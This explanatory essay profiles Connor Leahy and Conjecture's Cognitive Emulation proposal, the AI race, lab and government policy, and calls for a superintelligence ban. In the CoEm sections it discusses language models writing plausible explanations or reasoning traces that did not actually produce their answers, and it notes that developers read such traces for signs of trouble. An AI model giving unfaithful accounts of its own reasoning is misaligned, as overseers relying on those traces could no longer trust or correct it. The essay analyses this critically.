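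However, a CoEm would not be aligned. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that an aligned system ordered to shoot its owner in the foot would refuse and bring flowers instead, while a CoEm would take off the whole leg. He hoped careful people could use CoEms to speed up research, including on real alignment.

### One program, written two ways

Leahy's main example on Clearer Thinking was a user who can't code and asks an AI for a program. He didn't say what the program should do, but it might, for example, remove duplicate names from a charity's mailing list.

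Leahy argued that GPT-4's explanations of its code need not have any connection with how it produced the code. When GPT-4 returns code, the user can't tell whether it does the job, deletes the wrong people's data or contains something malicious. If the user asks for an explanation, GPT-4 will write a plausible one, but if the user deletes that and asks again, it may write a completely different one.

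A CoEm would return the code with a record of the reasoning that led to it. One step might be a rule that two entries belong to the same person if the surname and address match. The user could open that step, see the evidence for it, and realise that it would merge the entries of a mother and daughter who live together. The user could then correct the rule, and the system would rebuild the program from there. Leahy called such a record a causal story, because the recorded steps would be the ones that produced the result.

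Leahy thought this was possible because people already work this way. Nobody understands all of a modern computer, but engineers can explain every part of it to one another, or they could not have built it. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain and produce the orderly argument afterwards. Leahy largely agreed. He said language models could supply the hunches, and that reproducing human intuition cleanly might take 50 years of research. But scientists have to compress their hunches into words before colleagues can use them, and he believed most of science happens in that exchange, on paper and in institutions.

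### Objections to CoEm

A system can produce human-like output without human-like computation. A language model can write "the surnames match, so these are the same person" after reaching its answer in some other way, which is Leahy's complaint about GPT-4's explanations. A CoEm could avoid this only if each part received nothing but the written result of the previous part. An auditor could then alter a step and see whether the final program changed accordingly. The steps would also have to be small, since a single step labelled "write the program" would not help the user.

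On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Cognitive Emulation* who plays chess objected to the slogan. The reader argued that good human players rely on an opaque sense of which moves look promising, plus a shallow search, and that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero seemed to play in much the same way. If so, a machine that is good at chess for human reasons would be full of Magic. Leahy's answer about science doesn't apply well to chess, because players don't need to put their hunches into words.

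Other readers doubted that CoEm could compete. One thought it would take 10 to 15 years, while ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. Another said it resembled the hand-built AI that researchers had tried for decades before neural networks overtook it. Conjecture conceded that its path to AGI was slower, and noted that AlphaZero is simpler and stronger than Deep Blue, the older chess machine that needed far more custom human work. So CoEm depended on somebody slowing the other labs down, which Leahy was also campaigning for.

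ARIA, a British government research agency, has since run into a similar difficulty. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme planned to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much safer than general-purpose chat access and had numerical safety guarantees. ARIA narrowed the programme in 2026 because frontier AI had advanced faster than it projected, and companies had made risky models openly available after all. The programme now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce software with mathematical proofs of correctness.

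Those tools may offer a different solution for the user who can't code. A proof checker examines the finished program, so it doesn't matter how the AI came up with it. But someone must first state exactly what the program should do, and Leahy is concerned with tasks that nobody can fully specify. A checker would certify the rule that merges the mother and daughter if the user had asked for it.

The last difficulty is that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. Ordinary mistakes add up. If each of 100 steps is independently right 99% of the time, the chain is right only about 37% of the time. Several LessWrong readers were more worried about speed and numbers. They said that one human-level reasoner at human speed is worth little more than an employee, but a thousand running a thousand times faster would be a different kind of system, with dangers that nobody had bounded.

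Leahy accepted much of this. He said that someone who put a CoEm in a loop, as the program AutoGPT does with GPT-4, and told it to invent nanotechnology would break its bounds, and that he expected everyone to die as a result. He wanted to give one person the equivalent of a thousand human-level assistants, but earlier in the same interview he had said that a thousand sociopaths as clever as John von Neumann could probably destroy the world. A CoEm has neither malice nor scruples. Leahy said it couldn't invent anything von Neumann couldn't have, but that still allows a great deal. By his own argument, keeping each part at human level does not keep the whole system safe. He concluded that such systems would need the kind of security that states give their most dangerous secrets, which falls well short of his demand that a sound method never fail.

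### What Conjecture built

Conjecture withheld the technical details to avoid helping competitors. One LessWrong reader said that without them the proposal sounded like a wish. That July, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave a rough outline. The company would train small models for specific tasks, build libraries of reusable routines from them, keep a person in charge and avoid autonomous agents. Conjecture expected this approach to replace the risk of misaligned AI with the risk of people misusing AI.

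By the end of the following year, Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, now described the goal as "cognitive software", meaning instructions that you could write on paper for an intern but could not yet express in ordinary code. They retold a story about Oracle's database, whose code is supposedly so tangled that its engineers run millions of tests after changing one line. They argued that AI developers were worse off because they can't test a neural network part by part. The old aim of building from parts that people understand is still recognisable, with more emphasis on useful software.

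The company also had a tool called Tactics. In December 2024 Conjecture published guides to using it for a simple text game and for a clone of the web game Infinite Craft. These demonstrations are modest for a method meant to help humanity survive AGI, and they don't test whether a recorded chain of reasoning is the one that actually produced the output. The newest articles on the company's site date from that month, and Leahy has since left to campaign at ControlAI. Conjecture's public work does not include a complete CoEm, so the proposal's central promise remains untested.

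Meanwhile, the big labs developed something a little like a CoEm's trace. Many of their models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Leahy's warning about GPT-4's explanations applies here too, because written reasoning is a dependable guide only if it produced the answer. A CoEm could have the same problem if one of its parts can solve a hard task without writing anything down, because a single harmless-looking step could then contain a lot of unrecorded reasoning. Conjecture's plan to use small models trained for narrow tasks would limit this, but it would also put the company further behind the labs it hoped to replace.

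## What Leahy said about labs, governments and money

Leahy didn't expect any alignment method to be ready in time, so a lot depended on who was building the most powerful systems and whether anyone could slow them down. He ranked the contenders in the 20 April 2023 episode.

### Who was ahead

Leahy put OpenAI clearly first. He thought Anthropic might already have passed DeepMind, but DeepMind revealed too little for him to be sure. He placed Meta well behind and said that Apple, as far as he could tell, was doing nothing. He rated Character.AI, a chatbot start-up co-founded by transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer, above the technology giants. Chinese companies, he said, were far behind and would not catch up soon. Unless something such as governments or a public revolt intervened, he saw a 70% to 80% chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would be the one to build transformative AI,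 meaning AI that changes society on a vast scale.

Docker wondered why companies with so much money couldn't catch up. Leahy answered that Google had failed to keep Noam Shazeer, and that its chatbot Bard had arrived late and disappointed. He said money does not guarantee a leader who can push a hard project through, or staff with tacit knowledge. He gave the example of an obscure setting that controls how long the size of earlier adjustments affects later ones during training. An engineer turns it down, and the only available reason is that "Noam said so". He said chipmaking was similar, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has skills it has never written down and probably couldn't.

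As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Leahy picked the right three. He was less accurate about big companies. Google recovered, and in 2024 it hired Shazeer back, which suggests that a rich company can sometimes buy tacit knowledge by hiring someone who has it. Leahy's contempt for Google was also hard to reconcile with his own forecast, since Google already owned DeepMind.

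He had been even more dismissive of China in the Future of Life Institute episode of 26 January. He called the Chinese threat a "terrible meme" and said that bureaucracy and ideology held back the country's scientists and that many of the best ones left for America. In April he added that China was failing to match TSMC's chips. He conceded that China would matter if AGI took longer to arrive.

The point about chips has held up best. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the strongest public ones and rely less on foreign hardware than before.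 TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek said Huawei chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models.

### January 2023: stopping, and paying for research

In the January episode, Docker's main objection to slowing down was that someone less scrupulous would take over, so it mattered whether China could catch up. Leahy replied that this assumed people would go on being stupid, since sensible competitors would stop too. He said he couldn't promise to be smart, but he thought he was fairly good at not being stupid and that most people weren't. If humanity stopped being stupid, he said, everyone would look at the danger, agree not to build AGI, and not build it, but he didn't expect that to happen.

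Leahy thought the worry was exaggerated even without such good sense. He said that only the top few labs mattered, and that the people running the next tier didn't want to kill everybody. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, was someone you could talk to. He added that American companies obey their government: "If the US government said, no more AGI, there would be none."

This argument was stronger when the nearest foreign rival was far behind. Suppose American labs stopped today with a six-month lead, and a Chinese lab then advanced at half their former speed because it had fewer chips and nobody to copy. It would catch up in a year. American labs could therefore pause for a few months and still be ahead, but a permanent pause would need China's agreement.

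Leahy was nevertheless very sceptical about governments trying to slow AGI, because he considered them too incompetent and divided to do it well. He thought a few labs were easier to coordinate with than the US government. He expected governments to get involved anyway if AGI took five years or more, and American officials to move quickly once the Pentagon treated it as a national threat. He said they would break everything by default, and that the realistic goal was to help them avoid stupid choices, mostly by talking to them. He had been surprised by how willing officials were to listen.

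Leahy thought spending nothing on alignment was one of the stupid choices. He suggested that DARPA, the US defence research agency, put $10 billion into it. He wanted DARPA's style of funding because nobody knew which approach would work, and the agency could back strange projects and tolerate failures. He thought charitable funders were more timid because the public blames a donor for a failed project more than it blames a rich person who never tried. He also thought that declaring alignment a national priority would help even without funding, by making the subject respectable for academics.

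Leahy estimated that perhaps 200 people worked full time on alignment. Ten billion dollars would have come to $50 million for each of them, so nearly all of it would have gone to people who were new to the subject or had relabelled their existing work. When Docker asked how to stop "alignment" from becoming a buzzword in this way, Leahy said that would require being smart. They also discussed $100 million, which would have come to $500,000 per person and looks much easier to spend well.

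He also conceded that officials might fund work that made AI more capable, or pay only for military uses, which he said would obviously be fatal. Someone from the defence industry had told him that the armed forces were holding back from AI mainly because they couldn't interpret it or hold it accountable, so research into how networks work could, he said, speed up military adoption. He thought alignment could also become a fight between left and right, as climate change had.

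Leahy's defence was that a government already spending $10 billion, even badly, would be easier to steer towards good research than one spending nothing. This is much less convincing if the money makes AI more capable, because by his own account that would leave less time to redirect the spending, though it may be true of money wasted on irrelevant projects. Docker had raised OpenAI as a warning, because critics say it began with safety in mind and ended up increasing the danger. Leahy agreed that this happens by default.

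### What changed by April

Between the two conversations, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which Leahy signed. In the 20 April episode he welcomed the public's alarm, though he said it could still turn out badly. He said ordinary people did not understand the details but could see that racing towards an abyss was a bad idea, while many machine learning professors refused to consider that their own work might be dangerous.

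Docker asked whether an overreaction might halt safety research as well. Leahy thought this very unlikely when people wouldn't even accept a moratorium on models larger than GPT-4. He called the moratorium the easiest rule to carry out and monitor, since very few organisations could train such a model and the rest of AI research could go on as before. It was still very hard to achieve politically, and it would get harder to monitor as computing became cheaper and more developers could reach the limit.

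Leahy said his view of military control had softened. He had once opposed it more strongly, but the present course looked so bad to him that he was willing to compare it with unpleasant alternatives. He said that armed forces in democracies have a chain of command and courts martial, and that a senator who wants a hearing can usually get one. They are also slow to adopt equipment they can't rely on, and he would have been delighted if every AI system had to be as dependable as a flight control system. He admitted that this was a rosy picture and that the Defense Department could instead run a Manhattan Project to build something far larger than GPT-4. When asked to compare a military takeover with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, running things as fast as possible, he said it was "not obvious" which was worse.

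The reliability argument depends on the armed forces keeping their standards when they believe a rival is ahead, which is when they would be most tempted to drop them. Secrecy would also weaken the oversight Leahy relied on, because senators can't easily question a programme they know little about.

In April, Leahy still thought, as he had in January, that governments were clumsy and bound to get involved, that China was far behind, and that the most likely outcome was that everyone would die. He didn't repeat his remark that labs were easier to coordinate with than the government. He now said that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could use all the right words about alignment, but they were "still racing to AGI" without a solution.

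### Why Conjecture was a business

In the Future of Life Institute episode of 26 January, Docker asked Leahy, who ran the company Conjecture, whether starting a company was the best way to fund safety research. Leahy said a software start-up was the most likely way for an organisation to go from nothing to a billion dollars quickly. He said a non-profit without a rich patron would run out of money, and one with a patron would depend on that person's wishes and luck. As a warning, he mentioned the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had invested in Conjecture.

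Leahy would have preferred a market in impact certificates, in which donors buy shares in the good a charity does and the shares rise in value if the charity succeeds. He didn't think this could work in present-day society.

Docker objected that a business would be pushed to choose profitable work over useful work. Leahy said this was a fault in how society hands out rewards, since money from a billionaire comes with pressures too. He also endorsed an essay arguing that people remain responsible when they act on bad incentives. Neither reply removes the problem, because identifying the source of the pressure does not weaken it, and a founder's sense of responsibility protects a company only while that founder is in charge and investors are willing to wait.

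Some investors did care about alignment. The investment firm Plural, whose partner Ian Hogarth backed Conjecture, described alignment on its website as a major unsolved challenge and warned of a real risk that AGI would not share human preferences. Even investors who share a company's goals may want a return, though.

Another way to restrain a company is a windfall clause, in which a developer promises to share the profits of AGI widely after repaying its investors. Leahy called this a "cute marketing stunt". He said a contract to hand over the philosopher's stone is worth little if the person who finds it also has a handgun, and that a medieval peasant would have laughed at the idea of enforcing a contract against the king. He did think he could learn something about people from the sincere promises they made, and he trusted some of them more as a result.

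Leahy's argument is persuasive for a company whose AI could defeat the state. A company whose AI was only very profitable would still have to answer to the courts, so a windfall clause could do some good. But if Leahy is right about the extreme case, a charter or an independent board would work no better there than a windfall clause, and it matters a great deal whether any company builds such an AI. He took up that point the following year.

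### Conjecture's critics

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They thought most of its public research fell below the standard of a workshop paper, with unclear assumptions and selective evidence. The company had raised about $10 million and grown from four people to at least 22 before it had promising results. They also said that under Leahy, EleutherAI had added to the AI race, because the founder of Stability AI, which had ambitions to build AGI, had recruited much of his early team there.

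The critics' most specific worry was about profit. If Conjecture built a successful product, a competitor could copy it using a more powerful model. Conjecture would then have to train leading models itself or pay its rivals for theirs, and either would intensify the race. They suggested a rule transferring voting control to an outside board if AGI seemed near or the company's investment passed a certain level.

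Conjecture called the assessment a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point, saying some criticisms were out of date and others relied on private conversations it couldn't respond to. It agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already admitted this publicly. A commenter with no stake in the company added that a lab pursuing long shots will usually have little to show until one succeeds. On the race, Conjecture replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it, and that anyone who wanted to stop them should push for a ban.

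Conjecture never settled the question about its business model, because its products never made enough money for it to face the dilemma the critics described. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing.

### The labs' case, and *The Compendium*

In 2024 Leahy and four co-authors published *The Compendium*, an introduction to AI risk for people without a technical background. He discussed it with Docker in the Future of Life Institute episode of 22 November that year. He divided the people building AGI into five groups: those who hope to create a utopia, big technology companies seeking power, believers in all technological progress, a few who would welcome AI replacing humanity, and opportunists. He put Anthropic and many people at OpenAI in the first group. He thought the utopians had started the race, and the big companies were now funding it and taking it over.

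Docker put to him the labs' main argument, that if others are going to build AGI anyway, it is better for careful people to build it first. A lab at the frontier can also study the most capable systems. EleutherAI had earlier made a similar argument for training large models.

Leahy accepted that racing might be rational for each lab, and said that was how the disaster would happen. He added that people who worry enough to stop will leave the labs, so those who remain worry less. He said a lab leader who really felt trapped in a race should go to the president, the United Nations, the unions and the newspapers and beg for help in stopping everyone at once. He accused the companies of copying the tobacco industry by asking for more studies and voluntary commitments to gain time.

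Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI carries a 50% risk of catastrophe if careless labs build it and 30% if a careful lab does, and that the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of finishing first if it joins the race. Joining then lowers the overall risk from 50% to about 43%. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry, and this adds seven points to the risk whoever wins, the benefit is gone. The labs' case therefore depends on being much more careful than their rivals, having a good chance of winning, and not speeding up the race by much. Leahy disputes that they are that much more careful and that they speed up the race so little. He also thinks that "if we don't, others will" leaves out the possibility of stopping everyone.

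By then Leahy firmly believed that no private corporation should build AGI, at least for the foreseeable future. He said it was not for him to decide whether humanity should ever build it, and that the choice should be made democratically.

### The campaign for a ban

ControlAI's web page *Connor Leahy* lists him as US Executive Director and says he has briefed several governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Canada, on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. His policy has also become simpler. In January 2023 he doubted that governments should try to slow AGI at all. In 2026 the notes to Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* described him as thinking that an outright ban might be the safest path.

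In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued, however, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay supports Leahy's January claim that a lab can stop, and the estimate supports his later claim that one lab stopping alone achieves little.

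Proposals in Congress now go further than Leahy expected in April 2023, though none of the three compared in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That draft has only one Republican backer, so the party divide Leahy feared is a real obstacle.

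Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill closer to what Leahy wants, the first in the United States to propose banning the development of superintelligence. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers. In January 2023 Leahy could dismiss that problem because he thought they were too far behind to matter. Chinese models are now only months behind, so a lasting ban would need the kind of international agreement he told lab leaders in 2024 to seek.
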